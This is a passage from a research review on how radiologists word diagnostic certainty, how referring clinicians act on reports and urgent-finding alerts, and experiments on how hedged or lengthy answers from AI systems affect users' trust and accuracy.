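Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, argue that poor agreement comes partly from the task, because few people can rank a dozen phrases consistently. They instead asked radiologists at a teaching hospital to match 26 terms to five levels of probability, from 1 (below 10%) to 5 (above 90%), and 54 of 107 replied. Their answers clustered much more tightly than rankings do. "Likely" averaged 3.7 and "may represent" 3.1, both with a standard deviation of about half a point. "Not excluded" had the widest spread, averaging 1.6. However, broad levels make agreement easier. Only radiologists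 took part, so the study provides little evidence about referrers.

In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), Shinagare, Lacson and colleagues named a level of confidence and asked radiologists at one academic hospital which of 16 phrases they would use for it. Of 239 radiologists, 142 answered.

| Level of confidence | Most popular phrase | Share choosing it |
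|---|---|---|
| 100% | "consistent with" | 45% |
| Very high | "highly suggestive of" | 47% |
| High | "most likely" | 31% |
| Intermediate | "may represent" | 51% |
| Low | "unlikely" | 47% |
| Very low | "very unlikely" | 40% |

Only "may represent" reached a majority, and only barely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.217. It measures how consistently radiologists choose words, not how well readers understand them. Two radiologists who write "most likely" and "highly suggestive of" for the same degree of confidence lower the score, although a referrer might read both correctly. The first row is more worrying because nearly half of the radiologists used "consistent with" to mean that they were certain, when in ordinary English it means only that the image does not contradict a diagnosis.

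Patients, who increasingly read their own reports, may understand the phrases in yet another way. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 survey by Mityul, Gunn and others on how patients and radiologists differ in the confidence they attach to common phrases.

### How often the phrases appear

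*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology* is an audit of 5,598 abdominal scan reports from one American hospital department over three months of 2016. A program searched the impressions for 16 certainty phrases and found at least one in 2,071 reports (37%). Only 119 of those (6%) contained one of the three phrases that earlier surveys had found to be well understood: "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely". Among individual senior radiologists, the share ranged from 0 to 14%. It was similar for reports written with trainees and reports written by senior radiologists alone.

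The audit recommends educating radiologists to use the well-understood phrases more. But two of the three phrases express near certainty that a disease is present, and the third expresses doubt that it is. A radiologist who thinks cancer is 60% likely cannot honestly use any of them. The 6% therefore reflects both careless wording and how often abdominal scans leave radiologists uncertain. It was higher for CT and MRI than for X-rays, which show less detail.

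Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, searched a much larger set of 642,569 impressions written by 171 radiologists at one centre between 2011 and 2015. About 34% contained at least one term of uncertainty. The share was 55% for chest specialists and 30% for general radiologists. It was also higher for inpatients (40%) than for outpatients (28%), perhaps because inpatients have more complicated illnesses.

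Some of the variation seems to be personal. Individual radiologists used such terms in between 20% and 55% of their reports, and radiologists in the same specialty also differed. Years of experience did not predict who used them more often, although that comparison covered only the 20 busiest radiologists. Referring clinicians can allow for these habits only if they know the radiologist.

The totals in such audits depend heavily on which words the program looks for. *Adoption of a diagnostic certainty scale in abdominal imaging* (Glazer, Budiawan and colleagues, 2022) found certainty phrases in 65% of 124,501 abdominal reports, nearly twice the share in the 2016 audit, but this difference does not show that radiologists had become less sure.

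### Comparing the words with what patients had

To check whether a radiologist who writes "likely" is right as often as the word implies, researchers need to know the diagnosis; counting phrases is not enough. Appendicitis suits this check because surgeons usually remove the appendix and a pathologist examines it.

*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) covers 983 CT reports from a hospital in Bangkok. One radiologist sorted the impressions by their wording alone into negative, indeterminate and positive, counting "likely" as positive. Appendicitis was present in 0.8% of the negative group, 36% of the indeterminate group and 95% of the positive group.

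Two other radiologists then read the 152 indeterminate reports, without the scans, to judge what the writer had meant. They decided that 33 of the reports meant "no appendicitis", and only one of those 33 patients had the disease. In one such report, the radiologist had written that appendicitis could not be excluded when the appendix was only borderline in size. The text of the report contained enough evidence for a firm answer, but the impression section did not give one.

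*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method, which also suggests better phrases. It treats each phrase as a probability distribution, a curve showing how strongly the phrase suggests each value from 0 to 100%, whereas earlier methods gave each phrase one number, such as 75% for "likely". Wang and colleagues fitted the curves to a survey of 142 radiologists that they cite as Shinagare and colleagues (2023), apparently the same survey as above. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes the curve for "consistent with" as having a steep peak between 90 and 100%, and the curve for "may represent" as having a broad hump around 50%.

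The next step compares the phrases with outcomes. Each report counts partly towards every band of probability that its phrase covers. For each band, the method compares the average probability that the phrases express with the share of cases in which the disease was present, and then averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of reports in the band × gap between stated probability and actual share).

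An invented example uses three bands, with average probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, whereas Wang and colleagues use 100 bands. Suppose the curve for "may represent" has 10% of its weight in the low band, 80% in the middle band and 10% in the high band. The curve for "likely" has 20% in the middle band and 80% in the high band. A radiologist uses each phrase for 100 patients who may have fluid in the lungs. CT scans find fluid in 40 of the "may represent" patients and 60 of the "likely" patients.

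| Band | Reports counted in it | Stated probability | Fluid found | Gap × share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 × 0.05 = 1 point |
| Middle | 80 + 20 = 100 | 50% | 32 + 12 = 44 of 100 (44%) | 6 × 0.50 = 3 points |
| High | 10 + 80 = 90 | 80% | 4 + 48 = 52 of 90 (58%) | 22 × 0.45 = 10 points |

The calibration error is 14 points, mostly from the high band, where the radiologist was overconfident. If the radiologist replaces every "likely" with "may represent", all 200 reports carry the same phrase, and half of the patients have fluid. The middle band is then perfectly calibrated, the low and high bands are each off by 30 points but hold only a tenth of the reports each, and the overall error falls to 6 points.

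The final step is to calculate such a change for every possible replacement and combine the best replacements into a map from old phrases to new ones. The recommended change may cover only some uses of a phrase, such as 30% of the reports that use "likely". A penalty discourages maps that greatly change how often each phrase appears.

That penalty matters because calibration can improve while a report becomes less useful. In the example, a referrer could tell patients with a 60% chance of fluid from patients with a 40% chance until the change gave all of them the same phrase. It would be better to keep two phrases and shift both down the scale.

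Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, for patients who had both scans within 12 hours. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT as the truth. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an image. For fluid in the lungs, the map recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely". For atelectasis it recommended "may" in place of "absent", according to the main text. (A caption gives "present", a change that would lower confidence instead of raising it.)

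Across diseases, radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Part of this pattern may come from the method. In the example after the replacement, "may represent" averages 50% and is right exactly half the time. Because the phrase covers a range, the method scores the low band as underconfident and the high band as overconfident. Errors in the diagnoses treated as true push the results the same way. Those diagnoses came from CT reports, which contain certainty phrases of their own, and the language model that extracted them was right about 91% of the time in a test.

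The curves also describe what radiologists mean on average. A radiologist who always uses "likely" for 60%, and is right 60% of the time, will look overconfident despite using the word consistently. But the average meaning is the relevant one for a referrer who doesn't know that radiologist's habits.

Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on leading language models of 2024, which answered questions and chose one of 12 phrases to express their confidence. The models were often better calibrated in words than in percentages. On science exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a calibration error of 18 points with percentages and 7 with phrases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had errors of 24 and 6. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the three largest models had errors of 22 to 28 points with phrases. The replacement map cut these errors to between 4 and 10 points, about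 as well as older methods that adjust numbers.

The models achieved their good results with words using phrases and probability curves supplied by GPT-4o. When they instead used phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, their errors on the science questions were about 19 to 22 points, compared with 9 to 13 with GPT-4o's list in the same test. The two sets differed in their phrases as well as their meanings, but the comparison suggests that an AI system can use "probably" accurately by its own definition and still mislead its readers.

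### Evasive hedging and useful doubt

Radiologists often criticise hedging and joke about it. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, quotes a spoof news story about a master radiologist who lists every known disease and ends with "Clinical correlation required". Brady thinks almost all radiologists avoid committing themselves at times. But Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report*, point out that radiologists face considerable diagnostic uncertainty more often than not, so a report that expressed no doubt would often be false.

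McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, separates the two by purpose. Hedging is evasive and serves to avoid commitment, whereas an appropriate statement of uncertainty tells the referrer something about the case. A reader cannot see the writer's purpose, but can see what the sentence offers. Compare two invented impressions of the same X-ray:

- "Pneumonia cannot be excluded. Correlate clinically."
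- "The patch at the right base is about equally likely to be pneumonia or collapsed lung, because the patient did not take a full breath. Fever would favour pneumonia. If there is none, repeat the X-ray with a deep breath."

The first statement would be true of many healthy people, since an X-ray can miss early pneumonia. The referrer is meant to compare the image with the patient but isn't told what to look for. The second statement is no more certain, but it gives the odds, the source of the doubt and two ways to reduce it.

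Counting words cannot distinguish real doubt from evasion. To validate their program, Callen and colleagues had two radiologists read samples of impressions and mark those that were "uncertain" or "hedging". The program's results matched one reader's on 91% of reports and the other's on 84%, so ordinary terms of uncertainty predict that a reader will notice doubt. But the readers gave a single answer for both descriptions, so the study can't show how much of the doubt was evasive. In the Bangkok study, requests for "clinical correlation" appeared in 33% of the reports that remained indeterminate after rereading and in 6% of negative ones. Radiologists evidently use the request mostly when they are unsure, but that does not make it informative.

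Training that treats all doubt as hedging can encourage radiologists to sound more certain than their evidence warrants. Zafar and colleagues gave radiologists at a hospital in Karachi, Pakistan, two teaching sessions on certainty phrases. The number of phrases fell from 82 in 40 reports before the training to 57 in 50 reports after the second session. The share expressing high probability rose from 28% to 46%. They call this an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they did not check the diagnoses. A radiologist can delete "possibly" without seeing anything more in the image. The cases and the radiologists also changed between samples, so the training may not explain the whole shift.

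### Fixed words, graded scales and free text

The simplest remedy is a short list of phrases with agreed meanings. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a lexicon from 2009 that appears in every radiology report at their cancer centre, so the reader doesn't have to remember it. Lakhani and colleagues list its levels as "consistent with" (over 90%), "suspicious for" or "probable" (about 75%), "possible" (about 50%), "less likely" (about 25%) and "unlikely" (under 10%).

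A lexicon addresses misunderstanding directly, but only if radiologists adopt it. In São Paulo, 68% of radiologists fully supported the idea, compared with 86% of other doctors. Glazer and colleagues tracked how often radiologists added an optional scale to the end of their reports. It appeared in 3.6% of reports that used certainty phrases after one month, and in 40% after two years. Even full adoption would only standardize what the words mean. As Wang and colleagues note, rewording cannot make up for a limited ability to tell diseased lungs from healthy ones.

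Graded scales also link the level of suspicion to what the image shows. The best known is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, and similar systems exist for the prostate and lungs. If the rules connect particular features to a category, a second reader can check whether the image shows them. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology* notes that such systems cover only a few cancers and that other findings are harder to grade.

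The Bangkok study tested a scale of this kind for appendicitis. Its rules combined the width of the appendix with three signs of inflammation to produce four levels: negative, possible, probable and positive. The rules put 28% or 46% of patients in the two middle levels, depending on the cut-off for width, while the radiologists' original wording left 15% indeterminate. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues conclude that fixed rules leave out much of what an expert weighs. Their comparison is somewhat hard on the scale because it lumps together the two middle levels, which a surgeon could usefully tell apart. With the cut-off that left more patients in the middle, 12.5% of the "possible" patients had appendicitis, compared with 70% of the "probable" ones.

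McCoubrie prefers a third approach, taken from Hartung and colleagues' *How to create a great radiology report* (2020). In the report's conclusion, the radiologist explains the doubt in ordinary, conversational sentences and may invite the referrer to discuss it, though the invitation helps only if the referrer accepts. Free text lets the radiologist say where the doubt lies and what would resolve it, as in the second X-ray impression above. But it takes longer to write and read, and McCoubrie warns that referrers find long reports less reliable. Without agreed terms, "quite possible" is still ambiguous, even in a well-reasoned paragraph.

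A report could combine these approaches by using a defined phrase and then explaining it. The surveys and audits can show whether people understand the phrase, and comparisons with diagnoses can show whether it is accurate. None of these studies recorded whether a referrer went back to check anything. Suppose everyone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and radiologists report pneumonia as "likely" in 100 patients, of whom 75 have it. A referrer who understands every report correctly and treats all 100 will still treat 25 people for a disease they don't have. The referrer can infer from the word that about 25 of the verdicts are wrong, but needs evidence about the individual patients to find out which ones.

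## Records of what clinicians did after a report or an alert

A referrer may understand a report and still not act on it. Hospital records can show what the referrer did, at least when the radiologist recommended something specific, such as another scan. Researchers have used these records to study responses to ordinary recommendations and to the alerts that radiologists send about urgent findings.

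### How often referrers carry out recommendations

Estimates of how often doctors follow up on radiologists' recommendations range from about a third to almost nine-tenths. Hanley, Lotfi and colleagues (2017), in *Radiologists' Recommendations for Additional Imaging on Inpatient CT Studies*, found that doctors carried out one-third of the recommendations. Alsharif, Alasaad and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations*, found that doctors at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, had not carried out 278 of 523 recommendations (53%). White, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, tracked 593 recommendations made to a large primary care practice in Boston and counted 87% as closed, meaning that nothing remained to be done.

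Part of this gap comes from differences in what the studies counted as closed. White and colleagues treated a recommendation as closed if the referrer recorded a reason for rejecting it, chose another test or learned that the patient had refused. Counting only recommendations that were carried out lowers their figure to 74%. In Jeddah, 58 of the 278 patients had a different test instead, and 12 had already had the recommended one before the CT. Counting those as closed would raise the Jeddah figure from 47% to 60%.

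Whether doctors follow a recommendation also depends on the setting. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Recommendations for Additional Imaging of Incidental Findings* covers recommendations for further imaging of abnormalities found by chance on scans done for another reason. Doctors followed 39% of them overall. Among patients whose primary care doctor worked at the same institution, the share was 67% for outpatients, 46% for emergency patients and 36% for inpatients. An emergency doctor may never see the patient again, which presumably makes a scan due in six months easy to overlook.

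White and colleagues also compared features of the reports. Referrers closed 89% of recommendations that appeared in a dedicated section of the report and 64% of those that appeared elsewhere, although there were only 32 of the latter. They closed 94% of recommendations when the record mentioned a call or message between radiologist and referrer, and 85% otherwise. Radiologists probably call about the most worrying findings, so the call itself may not explain the difference. Referrers closed fewer of the recommendations with an explicit time frame (80%) than of those without one (92%), but more than half of the time frames were a year or longer, which gives patients time to move or change doctors.

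### Firm and conditional wording

The best-known study of wording is *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate*, by Harvey, Wu and colleagues (2015). They searched 29,138 chest X-ray reports from 2008 and found 1,316 that recommended a chest CT. They called a recommendation conditional if it depended on the referrer's clinical judgement and absolute if it did not. "Recommend chest CT" would be absolute, and "consider chest CT if the cough persists" would be conditional. Within 90 days, 67.8% of patients with an absolute recommendation had the CT, compared with 45.8% of those with a conditional one.

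Kavandi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Affecting Adherence to Outpatient Radiology Report Recommendations*, found that referrers followed 65% of 255 recommendations, and followed strongly worded and unconditional ones more often. In *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, 18 of 34 patients had breast imaging after a direct recommendation, but none of the 16 whose reports called it optional did. The second group is very small, and a doctor who skips an optional test is not going against the report.

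That problem affects all these comparisons, because a conditional recommendation asks the referrer to decide whether to act. White and colleagues reviewed the full medical records, so their results can be regrouped to show what the referrers decided. (Their text mentions 147 conditional recommendations, but the detailed results add up to 176.)

| What happened | Conditional wording (176) | Unconditional wording (417) |
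|---|---|---|
| Recommended action carried out | 96 (55%) | 341 (82%) |
| Clinician recorded that it was unnecessary | 40 (23%) | 5 (1%) |
| Closed in another way, such as a different test | 8 (5%) | 28 (7%) |
| No agreed plan | 18 (10%) | 8 (2%) |
| Plan agreed, but nobody ordered the test or the patient did not attend | 14 (8%) | 35 (8%) |

Conditional recommendations led to completed actions 27 percentage points less often than the others. Most of that difference disappears when recorded decisions are counted as well. In 25 of the 40 cases where the clinician saw no need to act, the radiologist's condition settled the matter, for instance because the patient did not smoke. These referrers were using the judgement that the wording left to them. However, 10% of conditional recommendations (18) ended without any plan, compared with 2% of the others. Some of those 18 referrers may have decided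 against the test without writing it down.

Radiologists also receive mixed advice about how firmly to word their recommendations. In a review of actionable reporting, meaning reports that a referrer can readily act on, McCoubrie endorses keeping direct instructions for clear-cut and emergency findings and otherwise writing "suggest" or "may consider", so that the referrer has some room. Later, McCoubrie cites Harvey and colleagues and tells radiologists to state the next steps explicitly and without conditions. McCoubrie also cites a survey in which 18 doctors who order PET-CT scans least welcomed advice on managing the patient and advice phrased as mandatory. General practitioners tend to want specific guidance, and specialists want less of it.

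Stating a definite condition partly solves this problem. "If the patient smokes, repeat the CT in a year" lets the referrer decide in seconds and record why, whereas "could consider repeat CT" gives no criterion for deciding. Referrers in the Boston practice closed about the same share of both kinds of recommendation (82% and 83%), so these records don't show that a clear condition gets more recommendations closed. It may still lead to better decisions, which closure rates don't measure.

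Radiologists can also add detail without becoming firmer. Guenette, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention to Improve the Clarity*, studied optional software that sent a recommendation to the referrer's inbox only after the radiologist had entered the type of scan, the time frame and the reason. Before the software's launch in 2019, 14% of 336 recommendations contained all three details, and in 2022 the share was 46% of another 336. Vague phrases such as "could be performed" became only slightly rarer, falling from 59% to 55%, and explicit conditions fell from 20% to 16%. Of the 124 complete recommendations that radiologists sent through the software in the 2022 sample, 36 had vague wording in the report itself. A referrer could therefore receive a definite request in the inbox and a noncommittal sentence in the report. Guenette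 and colleagues did not check whether referrers followed the recommendations or should have.

### Whether referrers followed the right recommendations

More compliance is an improvement only if the extra scans are worth doing. Harvey and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of wording in how often the CT scans showed abnormalities that needed attention, or cancers. *Effect of Recommendation Phrasing on Yield and Compliance of Radiologist-recommended Chest CT* (Vartanians, Alkasab and colleagues, 2011), an earlier conference abstract on the same X-rays, covers patients with no previous chest CT. Something that needed further tests or treatment appeared on 176 of 476 scans (37%) after direct recommendations and on 77 of 233 (33%) after conditional ones.

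Vartanians and colleagues conclude that conditional phrasing is likely to delay important diagnoses. That is plausible, but similar yields do not establish it, because nobody knows what the unscanned patients had. Suppose radiologists make 100 conditional recommendations, and referrers order 54 scans, of which 19 find something important. Those invented results fit either of these situations:

| | 25 of the 100 patients have something important | 36 of the 100 patients have something important |
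|---|---|---|
| Found among the 54 scanned | 19 | 19 |
| Missed among the 46 not scanned | 6 | 17 |
| Share of important cases scanned | 76% | 53% |
| Share of other cases scanned | 47% | 55% |

The referrers chose well in the first situation and no better than chance in the second. The first would arise if radiologists reserved conditional wording for less suspicious shadows, as they may well do. Firm wording would then lead referrers to order scans for more patients, many of whom wouldn't need them.

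None of these studies separates warranted from unwarranted compliance. White and colleagues deliberately accepted the judgement of both radiologist and referrer. Heinz, Kwee and Yakar (2019), in *Recommendations for additional imaging of abdominal imaging examinations*, came closest. They asked whether each recommended scan changed the patient's treatment or would have changed it. The recommendations came from specialists in Groningen rereading scans from other hospitals. Of the 138 recommendations that referrers followed, 43 changed the treatment. Of the 108 that they did not follow, Heinz and colleagues judged that only one would have, but they could not determine the effect of 98. The figures therefore do not establish that referrers were good at choosing which recommendations to follow.

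Full compliance with radiologists' recommendations may not be the right target. According to *Radiologists Vary in Follow-Up Imaging Recommendations*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, some radiologists recommend further imaging 2.8 to 6.7 times as often as others in the same specialty, and no one knows the right rate. In the Miami sarcoma study, referrers carried out most of the radiologists' recommendations, although the tumour board usually favoured something else.

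### Alerts about urgent findings

Some findings are too urgent to wait until the referrer opens the report. A working group of the American College of Radiology, the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, sorted such findings into three levels by how soon the referrer needs to know and decide (Larson, Berland and colleagues, 2014, *Actionable findings and the role of IT support*).

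| Level | Time to reach the referrer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Bleeding inside the skull, ectopic pregnancy |
| 2 | Hours | Appendicitis, unexpected blockage of the bowel |
| 3 | Days | Probable cancer that poses no immediate danger |

Boland, Duszak and Larson, in *Communication of Actionable Information*, describe how radiology departments should communicate findings and keep track of them. For a level 1 finding, the radiologist usually speaks to the referrer directly and records the date, the time and the person's name. For less urgent findings, an electronic message may be enough if the system can confirm that the referrer has looked at the report. If the referrer has not, the case goes to a member of staff whose job is to find the referrer and pass on the result. The department keeps a log so that it can audit how often the process works. Some systems also track the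 patient until the recommended test is done.

McCoubrie reports a poll of 96 delegates at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting referrers and 53% did not sort alerts into levels. Most (85%) sent alerts by telephone or email. Only 53% said they would send an alert about an unexpected cancer. The delegates were attending a session on reporting, so they may not be typical, but they probably care about the subject at least as much as their colleagues do. In the United Kingdom, national recommendations from 2022 called for each hospital to set up a team to coordinate urgent results, but McCoubrie could not find a hospital that had done so.

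The three levels also cover many findings. In *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports*, Visser, de Vries and Kors had two radiologists apply the levels to 1,000 randomly chosen reports from a university hospital in Rotterdam. Of these reports, 32.5% qualified for an alert, as did 46% of those from the emergency department. The hospital produced 124,909 reports in ten months, so following the rules strictly would have meant roughly 4,000 alerts a month.

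The two radiologists disagreed on the alert level, or on whether any alert was needed, for 19% of the reports. Visser and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to the official list of findings, which contains words such as "probable" and "highly suggestive". The larger disagreements were mostly about whether the referrer already knew of the finding.

Whether a finding needed an alert depended heavily on what the referrer already suspected. An alert for pneumonia adds little if the patient has a fever and a cough and the referrer suspects pneumonia, but it is needed if the referrer suspected a collapsed lung, because the treatment will change. One of the radiologists reviewed the 325 qualifying reports again with this in mind and judged that only 95 still needed an alert, which would cut the monthly total to about 1,200. This was one person's judgement, however, and it removed three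 findings from the most urgent level.

### Too many alerts, and reports without one

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts when many of them are unimportant. McCoubrie compares it to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. By the Rotterdam figures, about seven in ten alerts would be unnecessary, and AI systems that flag suspected brain haemorrhages can add more alerts. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on focus groups with 44 staff at two American veterans' facilities, in which primary care providers described receiving many alerts they considered unnecessary. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (Reece, Neal and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews with 37 primary care providers who had similar complaints. Doctors in these studies described being overloaded,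 but the researchers did not measure whether responses fell as the number of alerts rose, so the effect is likely but its size is unknown.

McCoubrie has seen radiologists accused of alerting too slowly, by the wrong route or to the wrong person. He argues that radiologists who fear blame respond by flagging every abnormality to several people, which increases the number of alerts.

The second drawback of alerts is that referrers may come to assume that a report without one contains nothing important. McCoubrie gives cases where this would be a mistake, such as a normal result from a test that often misses the suspected disease, or a minor finding that needs to be checked again in six months.

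Mayer and Sebro (2019), in *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology*, used the log of an electronic record system to check whether the clinicians who ordered 1,765 routine MRI scans of bones and joints ever opened the reports. After two years, 22% of the reports were still unopened. Radiologists in that hospital system sent very few alerts, so dependence on alerts is very unlikely to be the main cause. Some clinicians may have looked at the images themselves, which the study could not detect.

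Mayer and Sebro excluded another 29 scans because the radiologist had sent an electronic notice or telephoned about an abnormal finding, such as a fracture or a spreading cancer. The ordering clinician opened the report in only 17 of those cases (59%). The sample is small, and a message that stated the finding might have made the report seem unnecessary. But a clinician who read or heard only the message had the conclusion without the description behind it, and so had less to check.

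### Receiving a message and agreeing with it

Hospitals often judge an alert system by the share of messages that referrers acknowledge. Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020), in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, studied an Australian emergency department before and after it made acknowledgement compulsory. In the month before the change, they found no sign that anyone had acknowledged 157 of 553 abnormal reports on patients who had gone home. Independent emergency doctors judged 54 of these to be clinically significant, including one that described a possible lung cancer. Under the new system, senior doctors worked through a list every day and clicked a button under each report, and acknowledgement rose to 100%.

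A click shows that someone dealt with the message on the screen, but not that they read the report closely, agreed with it or did anything afterwards. Li and colleagues could not tell whether patients received better care. They cite earlier research on alerts for critical results, in which doctors failed to act in time about as often when they had acknowledged an alert as when they had not.

In the software that Guenette and colleagues studied, a high rate of resolved alerts does not show how many referrals went ahead, because "resolved" also includes referrals that somebody cancelled, possibly for good reasons. The Center for Evidence-Based Imaging's later report on the software, *Monthly ARRC March 2024* (2024), lists 1,318 new alerts, 1,309 acknowledgements, some of which may belong to alerts from earlier months, and 1,315 resolved alerts. In 58% of the resolved alerts the patient had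 the scan within the hospital group, while 17% were closed because follow-up was no longer necessary.

Asking referrers whether they agree with a recommendation is a better design than asking them only to acknowledge it, because the record then distinguishes an objection from an oversight. *Predictors of Physician Agreement With Radiologist-Recommended Follow-up Imaging* (Flash, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) examined what appears to be the same software, which let referrers record whether they agreed. They agreed with 8,331 of 9,406 recommendations (88.6%), and surgeons agreed less often than other doctors. The most common reason for disagreeing, given in 478 of 1,075 cases, was that the recommendation was not clinically relevant. However, agreeing may have been the quickest way to clear the message, and the study did not assess whether the referrers who disagreed were right.

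Clinicians also sometimes fail to act on plans they agree with. In 43 of the 75 cases that White and colleagues found still open, everyone had accepted the plan but nobody had ordered or scheduled the test. Different wording would probably not have helped these patients, because the referrer was already persuaded.

Records are least informative when clinicians did not act on a recommendation. In Jeddah, the notes gave no reason for 199 of the 278 recommendations that doctors had not carried out, and Hanley and colleagues found no reason for 39% of the recommendations not carried out in their study. In these cases, the referrer may have examined the patient and concluded that the radiologist was wrong, or may have meant to order the scan and forgotten. The record is the same either way, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the referrer questioned the verdict.

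Reece and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which radiologists wrote to primary care doctors whose patients were overdue for a six-month check after a mammogram. The share of women who missed the check fell from 72% to 33%. Many of the earlier omissions were therefore probably lapses rather than disagreements, although a reminder can also press a doctor who had doubts into going along. Some clinicians who don't respond to a report do disagree with it. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey about brain and spine imaging, only 20 of 59 clinicians said they always contacted the radiologist when they disagreed with a report.

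## Experiments on how firmly the AI speaks

Hospital records show that referrers act more often on firm recommendations, but not whether the recommendations they act on are correct. Researchers can test this in experiments by varying the wording at random and including verdicts they know to be wrong. They have varied how much doubt an AI system expresses, whether it sometimes declines to answer, and whether it tells people what to do or only describes the case.

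### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment on hedging by language models in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most lay people to answer from memory, but everyone could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links to sources. These were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

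Kim and colleagues showed one group of participants plain answers. For a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

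| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. But their evidence for preferring the first person is weak, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Agreement also fell more from plain to hedged answers in the impersonal group (84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

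Participants interpreted the two hedges differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

The randomly placed hedges couldn't show which answers were wrong, but they probably improved accuracy by prompting people to check, since a search could identify errors. In the first-person group, 34% of participants' answers to hedged questions drew on their own internet search, compared with 23% for plain ones. Several participants said they had searched because the AI sounded unsure.

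The group without AI still did best, because the AI was wrong so often. On questions the AI got wrong, 33% of people who saw its answer stated plainly answered correctly, compared with 65% of those who never saw its answer.

The benefit of hedging depends heavily on that high error rate, as a rough calculation shows. A first-person hedge lowered the share of people following a right answer from 92.2% to 89.2%, and the share following a wrong answer from 56.4% to 48.0%. Suppose hedges had the same effect for an AI system that is right 90% of the time and hedges 1,000 answers at random. People would reject 27 more of the 900 right answers and only 8 more of the 100 wrong ones. The two numbers would be equal if about 74% of the hedged answers were right. For impersonal hedges, which led more people to reject right answers, the figure is about 57%. Both thresholds rest on an exploratory analysis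 and would change with the task, but they suggest that a system should hedge only answers with a substantial chance of being wrong.

### What readers infer from phrases and length

A system can hedge selectively only if it has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether language models have this information and whether it reaches the reader. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, a number users normally don't see.

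In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people judged answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them.

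One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75 and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. When people misjudged the models' accuracy on the exam questions, they mostly overestimated it.

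Another group of participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty made people more confident in the answer. People also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of quality. A developer who lengthens a verdict to make it more helpful may therefore make it more persuasive even when it is wrong.

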